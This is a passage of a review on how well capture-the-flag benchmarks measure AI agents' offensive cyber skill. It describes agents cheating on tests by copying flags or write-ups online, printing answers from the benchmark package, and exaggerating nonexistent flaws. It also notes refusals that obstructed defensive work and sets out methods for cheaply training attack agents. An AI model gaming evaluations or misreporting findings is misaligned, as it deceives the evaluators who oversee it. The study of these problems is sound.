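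They also tried a simpler method, which looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the verified exploits and 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, so it was practically useless for telling them apart. The same command may reveal a carelessly stored flag or complete an honest analysis, depending on what came before it.

Shortcuts to a flag matter for training as well as testing. CTF-Dojo trained agents on 486 successful runs, each confirmed by a captured flag. If any of those runs contained a shortcut, the training reinforced it.

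### Reused puzzles and live contests

CTF-ABACUS can detect an agent that recalls a flag, but an agent that recalls the method and carries it out may leave much the same trace as one that discovered the method itself. Unpublished puzzles are a better safeguard.

For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live online contests in 2025. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 reused challenges from NYU CTF Bench. All six combinations of model and scaffold did better on the reused challenges.

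Contamination is a natural explanation. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most of the NYU challenges came out before the training cutoff of every model first tested on them. The solutions had even more time to enter the training data of the later models in CTFusion. But the live puzzles may also have been harder. The weights CTFtime gives to contests suggest that the two sets were of similar difficulty, but they are a poor guide to individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues rightly call their evidence suggestive.

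Researchers tried to isolate the effect of memory by instructing models not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the assignment. With one scaffold and two of the models, the number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weaker evidence than the live contests provide, because the instruction cannot make a model forget a write-up and may have discouraged it from using general knowledge that any player would be expected to have.

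The effect of web search is easier to see. One of the scaffolds, D-CIPHER, solved 12.59% of the reused challenges without web search and 24.07% with it. Across three models and 180 challenges, that is about 62 more solves. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, 63 in which the agent copied a flag and 8 in which it followed a write-up. Some of these attempts may have failed, but cheating on this scale could explain most of the rise.

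In the most striking case, the challenge was to reverse-engineer a compiled program. The agent found the benchmark's documentation, installed the benchmark's software package and used it to print the answer. This took some initiative and a good grasp of Python, but no reverse engineering.

Cutting off the web altogether would remove legitimate help too. Human players look up techniques all the time, and real attackers can also use a search engine. In another challenge, the agent read general guides to exploitation and then worked out the attack from the program itself. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, which introduced the DeepRed benchmark, kept web access but filtered out search results that mentioned the flag or a known write-up. A manual check of runs found no such leaks.

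Testing agents in a live contest can also disrupt the scoreboard, which is meant for the human players. Registering every agent as a separate team would have filled the rankings with machines, but if the agents had shared an account, the first to solve a challenge would have closed it for the rest. Lee and colleagues therefore placed a program between the agents and the contest. It keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, then checks later submissions itself. It also downloads each file only once, which reduces the load on the organisers' server.

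This limits the disturbance but does not eliminate it. The agents' team still takes a place in the rankings, and in contests where a puzzle loses value as more teams solve it, an extra solve slightly changes other teams' scores. Some organisers, such as RITSEC, do not want autonomous agents at all.

Researchers also cannot repeat a live contest under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues could not run each combination often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. But developers have little chance to tune a model to puzzles they have never seen. Anthropic, which has entered its Claude models in competitions against students and professionals, says a contest of a few days leaves too little time to improve the model and so gives an "honest snapshot" of its abilities.

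Reused puzzles may still be good enough for comparing models. In CTFusion, the reused set exaggerated how much the three models could solve, but they finished in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. Three models are too few to show that this usually happens.

### Tools, budgets and partial credit

Even on fresh puzzles, a score depends on both the model and the tools it is given. In 2026, *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared ten models on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 59% and Gemini 3 Pro second with 52%. In a separate comparison of environments, the agents' success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, than in ordinary Ubuntu. The Kali version had over 100 security tools already installed.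 The difference between environments was larger than the 7-point difference between the two best models.

Prompts written by another model and advice tailored to each category of puzzle often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools. The researchers also warn that their results partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold and the software that connects them, so a capable model may do badly because it formats its commands in an unexpected way.

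The 59% is much higher than the benchmark's early results. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which reviews published results on the same set, reports that GPT-4 had the best original result, solving 10 of the 200 challenges, or 5%. Models have certainly improved, but some of the rise comes from better tools, and the solutions have been public for years. Results are also harder to compare because researchers do not always use the same challenges. *CyberEvolver*'s own tests covered 192 of the 200, since eight would not start, and Lee and colleagues used 180.

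A tight limit on time or money makes a missing flag weaker evidence about skill, whereas a leaked write-up weakens the evidence from a captured flag. In the invented example, a skilled agent failed to capture the flag in 10% of runs and an unskilled one in 97%, so a missing flag was strong evidence that the agent lacked the skill. If a tight limit makes the skilled agent fail in 60% of runs, the unskilled agent, still at 97%, is only about 1.6 times as likely to fail, and a missing flag is very weak evidence.

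Researchers limit runs because thousands of attempts are expensive and an agent may otherwise keep repeating itself without making progress. But a three-dollar limit allows a cheap model many more steps than an expensive one. In CTFusion, running out of money was among the most common reasons for failure.

An agent's score can also depend on the software that reads its answers. *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a security model, also tested an open model called Kolibri-1 on the 171 subtasks of Cybench. The test was deliberately limited to one attempt and at most five steps, with no extended reasoning. Cybench's original software counted 4 correct answers. When the researchers changed how the software located the answer in the same transcripts, the score rose to 9.

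DeepRed was designed to score progress short of the final flag. It tested ten models on ten easy to moderate challenges, each of which required several steps to take full control of a machine. In preliminary tests, no agent captured a final flag, so counting only those flags would have given every agent a zero.

To award partial credit, the researchers used public write-ups to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest completed 5%. With checkpoints, the researchers could distinguish between agents that had captured the same number of flags and see where each one got stuck.

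Partial credit gives up some of the objectivity that made flags attractive, because somebody has to decide whether the agent reached each checkpoint. DeepRed uses one language model to summarise the run and another to mark it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best pair of models scored 0.72 against human markers, close to the 0.78 that the humans scored against one another. But with a poor summariser, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

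DeepRed's low scores don't cover some of the strongest models, because the researchers excluded any that cost more than $5 per million tokens of input or $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). They also stopped each run after 60 steps, though this may have mattered less, because most progress came in the first 20. After that, agents tended to repeat failed commands or start over.

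### How Cybench can be both saturated and mostly unsolved

These differences help explain how Anthropic could declare Cybench saturated in 2026 even though the median model in Milner and colleagues' study recovered only 36% of the benchmark's flags.

| Test | Model | Tasks attempted | Attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 30 | 93% |
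| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 10 | 100% |
| Milner and colleagues, August 2026 | Median of six models | 40 | 1 | 36% |

Anthropic published its figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The 93% is Opus 4.6's average for a single try, so repeated attempts don't explain the gap, although the model solved every task it attempted at least once in 30 tries. The three tasks that Anthropic left out because it could not run them don't explain the gap either, since the average would still have been about 86% if Opus 4.6 had failed them all.

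The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the models, the budget, the scaffold and the condition of the challenges. Some of the six models were probably weaker than Anthropic's, and the median doesn't show how well the best one did. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3 and counted it as a failure if the agent had not finished. They used D-CIPHER with its default settings, while Anthropic used its own set-up, with a code editor, several terminals and the Kali tools. At least one Cybench target in Milner and colleagues' study was unreachable because the agent could not resolve its address. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the $3 limit.

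Anthropic's figures may also contain errors. Its Cybench results record whether a model captured the flag, not whether it had seen the solution in training. Every challenge dates from 2024 or earlier, so methods recalled from training may have helped. But the April card also corrects an error that made scores too low, in which the grading software wrongly rejected some successful submissions.

A test can also hide real differences between models when it is saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that many benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were saturated. They made the two models look similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

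Other benchmarks have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years are saturated in months. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer reported Cybench in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had dropped a second security benchmark for the same reason.

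Developers still use CTFs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses 50 challenges from the testing company Irregular, 40 on individual skills and 10 on longer attacks. It describes the model's attack ability as "competent but clearly bounded", a conclusion that a saturated benchmark could not have supported.

Newer tests are also designed to make cheating harder. ExploitGym, which Anthropic used in September, generates a new secret flag for the test, so a model cannot have memorised it. A language model then reads the run to confirm that the agent exploited the intended flaw. In Anthropic's results, though, the model being tested was also the judge. Milner and colleagues used two judges to avoid this.

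### Which way the errors point

Some of these errors make an agent look too capable, and others make it look too weak.

| Source of error | Effect on the agent's apparent skill |
|---|---|
| It remembers the flag or the method from training | Too capable |
| It finds the flag or a write-up online | Too capable |
| The builders left the flag exposed | Too capable |
| It guesses the flag | Too capable |
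| Readers take success in one of many attempts for reliability | Too capable |
| The target is broken or unreachable | Too weak |
| The run is too short or the budget too small | Too weak |
| The tools are poor or do not suit the model | Too weak |
| The model refuses to attack | Too weak |
| The scoring program rejects a correct answer | Too weak |
| The test is too easy to separate the best models | Too weak, for the strongest model |

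Which errors matter most depends on how the score is used. A developer who cites a low score as a reason to release a model should worry about errors that make the model look weak, because a criminal with more money and better tools may get much further with it. Someone who cites a high score as proof that AI can replace a penetration tester should worry about recalled solutions and exposed flags. No single correction works for both uses, since verifying exploits can only lower a score and raising the budget will usually increase it.

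Both kinds of error can occur in the same run. When Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its Cybench target, it took the flag from a write-up in the contest organisers' public code repository. The intended attack was to download a folder that the website had left exposed and search its history for the secret. If the agent had not found the write-up, the broken connection would have made it look too weak, but the copied flag earned it full marks for an attack it could not attempt.

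## Do CTF scores predict what AI agents can do to real systems?

CTF challenges are designed to be solvable, unlike the networks that criminals attack. Even a score earned without cheating therefore predicts the danger an agent poses to real systems only if its skills carry over to those networks.

### What a puzzle leaves out and what it adds

The Night Bakery player receives the shop's address, but a criminal has to choose a shop first, and many of the shops they try will not have the flaw. To see how much this matters, the security company Wiz worked with the testing company Irregular on ten practice websites based on flaws found at real companies. Their *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that three models from 2025 solved nine of the ten when they got one address at a time. One site had much the same flaw as the Night Bakery. The real flaw it was based on had earned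 its finder $3,000, and the agents exploited the copy for less than $1.

When the agents got only the domain that hosted all the sites, they found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still no more than about $10. They jumped between sites and tested them superficially instead of following up promising leads.

CTF players also know that a solution exists and that finding the flag will confirm it. Wiz and Irregular found that without such a signal, agents tended to report flaws that were not there and exaggerate minor ones. Wiz and Irregular also tried an agent on a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers, where nobody knew how the intruder had got in. Given three web directories to start from, the agent spent about an hour trying sophisticated attacks on them and found nothing. A human investigator then searched for other directories and, in about five minutes, found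 a management page that accepted "guest" as both username and password.

As that page illustrates, CTF organisers make puzzles hard on purpose to separate good teams from better ones. Real systems are often insecure for more ordinary reasons, such as a default password or a missed update, so an agent that fails a professional-level puzzle might still get into a neglected network.

No defenders are watching during a typical CTF puzzle. An agent can try thousands of passwords without consequence, but doing so on a company's network may lead staff to disconnect the machine it is using.

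Real attacks also take many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step will finish a chain of 32 independent steps only about 19% of the time (0.95^32), unless it can recover from its mistakes. For this reason, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues for testing whole operations. Recent models had mostly saturated the company's single-task tests, but none had solved its new multi-step scenarios. Irregular supplies such tests to AI developers, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but government researchers were finding a similar gap.

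### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built two cyber ranges to measure how far agents get through a whole attack. One simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the other an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, that takes 7. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

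With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, but those would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated for the whole attack. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

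Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the agent can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

Later models soon finished both ranges. AISI calls the corporate network The Last Ones and the industrial system Cooling Tower.

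| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

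Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to solve The Last Ones, was also very good at CTFs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version had finished both ranges.

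AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, a simulated research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route to the target. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

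The agents started on a computer with network access but no login details. AISI told them to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password in the research division, but not how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

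They also had unintended help from a misconfigured router, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI described this starting position as "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, cloud services or real users. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login details harder to steal, because it did not work well in the simulation.

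*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable judgement of the models, since a bigger budget, better software or human guidance could improve their performance. It is less well supported as a judgement of attacks from outside a company because, with the router, the agents had less work to do. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

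### RAND's tests of people and agents

On the ranges, agents work alone. AISI also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study whether AI makes less skilled people more dangerous. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks included three complete attack chains.

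AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, compared with a 5-point difference among technical participants. An 18-point improvement would matter, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Models also refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

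The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different impression. It tested the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on the same challenges. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Aguirre and colleagues compared people with and without AI, so their result depended on whether participants asked good questions, understood the answers and carried out the advice. Sperisen and colleagues measured whether an agent could do the work, with a person there mainly to handle frozen processes. They also used newer models, so the studies cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting the model act.

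Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible because their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, but they did not repeat the trial with novices. One model also benefited from another model's earlier progress on a target. The researchers sensibly treat this as a warning about real systems that still contain traces of an earlier attack. However, at least one run did not start from a clean target, so its time and cost may be understated.

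### Known flaws in real software

Other researchers have made their tests more like real attacks by using flaws from widely used programs instead of invented puzzles. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects and mainly tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks from 139 projects that require the agent to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, whereas a player could read all of the Night Bakery in one sitting.

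Triggering a flaw often only crashes a program, but an attacker usually wants to take control of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this harder task with 898 real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an attack that retrieves a secret flag.

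Three models with nearly identical Cybench scores performed very differently. The Claude models' scores come from Anthropic, and *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured GPT-5.5's.

| Model | Success on Cybench | Working exploits on ExploitGym, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 15 of 898 (1.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 120 of 898 (13.4%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 157 of 898 (17.5%) |

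Mythos Preview built ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. The set-ups differed, and ExploitGym focuses on one difficult skill while Cybench covers several. But a model could evidently score above 90% on Cybench with very little ability to exploit real software.

The ExploitGym scores are also an imperfect guide to what agents can do to real systems. Wang and colleagues obtained them with standard protections switched off, and success fell substantially, though not to zero, when they switched the protections on. The agents were given a known flaw, which a real attacker might have to find. But the agents had only two hours, and a determined attacker would keep going.

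An agent does not always need to be good at writing exploits to take over a network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On another exploit-writing benchmark, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. Yet it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, because that range has a planted route through weakly defended machines.

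### Defenders and live targets

Attack-defence contests add an opponent, which most of these tests lack. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 two-team matches on Hack The Box, with one attacking agent and one defending agent on each team. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

The attacking agents got into the opposing system in 28.3% of cases, while the defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3%. But a repair is of little use if it breaks the service. Only 23.9% of teams repaired a flaw and kept everything running, and only 15.2% also kept the attackers out. Neither of the last two figures differed significantly from the attackers' success rate, so defence had no clear advantage by these stricter measures.

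Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. But with only 46 teams, they could easily have missed a real difference. They also counted a system as fully defended if the attacker never found a way in, so some defenders may have succeeded because their opponent was weak. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in attack-defence contests. Both studies used models from 2025 and software made by the researchers' own company, so they are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

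Kassianik and colleagues tested a different part of defence, working out from security logs what an intruder has done. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a public exercise based on recorded attacks. A larger budget helped much less in this exercise than in attacking. When the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per Cybench task, its success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its limit in the defensive exercise, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. However, models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs, and the exercise did not test whether they could stop an attack in progress.

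Bug bounties provide evidence from live systems, where nobody has planted the flaws. In the summer of 2026, the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, using open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that entrants searched networks belonging to government agencies, banks, airlines and other businesses. Tenzai's win is good evidence that AI can help a security company find real flaws among many possible targets, but weaker evidence about agents working alone, because Tenzai's staff built and ran the system. The contest also did not test the later steps of an attack, which bounty terms normally forbid.

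AISI has tested some of those later steps by letting several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. One model, using less than £150 worth of tokens, found a five-step chain by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Do CTFs overstate or understate the danger?

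At the start of 2026, there was a good case that CTF scores exaggerated what agents could do, because an agent could score highly on short puzzles and still be a poor attacker. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concluded that AI could help at many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

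The range results have made the part of this argument about long attacks outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy and succeeded every time. The objection about defenders remains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

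There is also good reason to think that CTFs understate the danger. Cybench was too saturated to show the large differences that ExploitGym revealed between the three models. AISI has the same problem with its own short tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not measure how much further they could go.

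CTF scores also don't account for how many targets an attacker can try. Suppose an agent can break into only 1% of the companies it tries, at $2 per attempt. Its solve rate on a benchmark would be 1%, and a developer might dismiss it as harmless. But a criminal who ran it against 10,000 companies would spend $20,000 and get into about 100 of them, or fewer if defenders noticed the campaign and warned one another.

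For organisations with weak security, the worry that CTFs understate the danger is now more convincing than the worry that they overstate it. Many of the obstacles missing from CTF puzzles are also missing from these organisations' networks, and their flaws may be easier to exploit than a puzzle made for experts. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. Tests have not yet shown whether CTFs overstate or understate the danger to a company whose security team watches its network and responds quickly. RAND and AISI want future tests to include active defenders.

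### From a score to a release decision

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has settled these questions. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

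These levels describe real attacks, so no CTF score corresponds to either of them. CTFs can still give an early warning. The scores of OpenAI's models on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI then warned that upcoming models might reach High. The company planned to restrict access, monitor use, train models to avoid complying with harmful requests and give qualifying defenders access through a separate programme.

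By December 2026, OpenAI had classed both Astra models as Critical but had still released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with the safeguards that AISI's testers had disabled, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A Critical rating under the framework therefore doesn't automatically block a release, and much depends on whether the safeguards work.

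CTFs are most useful in such decisions when a model does badly. If it fails simple puzzles despite good tools and a generous budget, it probably cannot carry out a whole attack. Once models solve nearly every puzzle, the developer needs to test them on cyber ranges and real software to distinguish High from Critical. Zero Energy comes close to one description of Critical, since the agents got a hardened target and a goal but no method, although the router made their task easier.

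Developers also have to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Kassianik and colleagues ran publicly available models on Cybench with safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% after refusing about nine in ten. These scores measure the safeguards rather than the models' skill. Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. For example, Fable 5 refused 5 of 93 attempts in the defensive exercise.

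If only the strongest model is protected, attackers can use others. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model related to Sol, refused far less often and solved 79.5% of the Cybench challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% and never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

A developer's safeguards can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability more easily than prevent it. AISI's findings suggest that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' attack skills in 2027. The NCSC has told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

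## Can a CTF benchmark help the attackers it is meant to warn about?

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones partly through training. Anyone who downloads a CTF benchmark to test an agent can also use it to train one, because the benchmark includes targets to attack and a program that checks whether each attack succeeded.

### How a test becomes practice

Suppose an agent solves puzzles like the Night Bakery one time in ten. A developer who runs it a dozen times on each of several hundred puzzles will probably see it solve most of them at least once. The developer then trains the model to imitate only the successful runs. This method, called rejection sampling, doesn't need an expert to read the runs, because the flag shows which ones succeeded.

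Reinforcement learning uses the check more directly, by rewarding the model when an attempt succeeds and making the actions that led to the reward more likely. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), researchers used both methods to train an agent to take full control of a Linux machine. They began with imitation. Because an agent that has only copied a teacher may fail in situations the teacher never met, they then let it practise by itself and rewarded it mainly for gaining control, which a program could verify. They deliberately kept hints about how to attack out of the reward.

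Developers now train agents on security tasks at a scale that no CTF archive could support. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on a language model, describes training agents to reproduce known flaws in real software. The agent receives a project and a description of a bug, and must construct an input that triggers it. The developers chose this task because OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software for bugs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. They consider the skill a foundation for both solving CTF challenges and writing exploits.

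The check has to be accurate, because a wrong verdict rewards the wrong behaviour. The MiMo developers judged CyberGym's method too unreliable. That method accepts an input only if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one, so it rejects a correct answer if the repair was incomplete.

Most improvements that make a benchmark better at warning about AI attackers also make it more useful for training them. Evaluators want reliable checks, varied tasks and flags that a model cannot have memorised, and so does anyone training an attacker.

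### What CTF-Dojo did with old puzzles

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* uses challenges from an archive of old CTF challenges that Arizona State University maintains on pwn.college, its teaching site, which people use in 145 countries. After removing any that appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use for testing, the researchers had 658 challenges from 50 contests held between 2011 and 2025.

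A language model wrote the files needed to package each challenge in a container. This took half a second per challenge on average, while an expert might need up to an hour. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed automatic checks in all three separate rounds of packaging.

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then made six attempts each at every challenge. They captured the flag in 1,006 attempts across 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two attempts per challenge and left out the longest ones, leaving 486 records in the training set.

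Players had written up their solutions for other people to learn from, and these write-ups made the collection more productive. The researchers gathered 8,361 write-ups, found matches for 150 challenges, removed the flags and gave the models the remaining text as hints. With the hints, a model solved 217 challenges on average, up from 168. The researchers then deleted the hints from the records, so the trained model saw solutions that appeared to have been found without help.

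The largest model trained on the records, with 32 billion parameters, improved on all three test sets. The table shows its success rate with one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 60.0% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 20.3% | 31.9% |

The overall gain of 11.6 percentage points amounts to about 37 more tasks, over half of them high-school puzzles. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting rate as 22.0%, which would make the gain 9.9 points. Two smaller models gained 4.7 and 7.1 points.

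By the standards of late 2026, when the best models have saturated Cybench, the trained model is not very dangerous. The method used to train it is more worrying. CTF-Dojo used only 486 records, and its results were still rising almost linearly when the records ran out. An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, needed 9,464 records to reach a slightly higher score.

The researchers acknowledge that their approach makes it technically easier to train powerful attack agents. They argue that developers can use such agents to find and repair flaws, that the spread of these abilities is "not only possible but imminent", and that open research with thoughtful safeguards is essential to strengthening defences. But their statement does not specify any safeguards. Releases like this one also help to make the spread imminent, which weakens that part of their argument.

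They also propose a live benchmark that would automatically package challenges from current contests. This would give evaluators new puzzles, which are the best protection against memorised answers. The benchmark would also collect successful runs as training data, so each weekend's contests could be used to train AI attackers as well as test them.

### What an attacker can do with $36

CTF-Dojo came from researchers at Monash University and Amazon, who had more resources than most criminals. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a group led from Princeton University, asked how far an attacker with a very small budget could improve an agent without help from an expert or a stronger model. They argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because attackers can usually tell when they have succeeded, and the money they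 can make justifies spending more on computing.

An attacker's success depends heavily on whether it can try again after a failure. An agent decoding a file on its own computer can make a thousand attempts under identical conditions, but one guessing passwords on a company's website may be locked out after five. CTF containers can usually be reset, so an agent can practice on them any number of times.

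Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, with the agent software from NYU CTF Bench. They removed the tool for giving up. After dropping 10 broken tasks from InterCode-CTF, they set aside 54 for improving the agent and 36 for testing it. They tried five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more turns in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
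- training the model on its own successful runs;
- having the model redesign the workflow it follows.

The budget was eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks on a single attempt. Within the budget, its success rate rose to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

Rewriting the instructions worked best. Eight hours was enough for about 15 rounds of rewriting or 33 ordinary repeats, but rewriting was still more effective because the agent could learn from its last mistake.

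The headline comparison is between a single attempt and the best of several, so it includes the gain that any agent gets from trying again. This is fair for a target that an attacker can reset, since one success is enough. It is less informative about a target like a company's login page, where early failures may alert someone, and Wei and colleagues treat such targets separately. The test also used high-school puzzles, which a 2024 model was already fairly good at solving.

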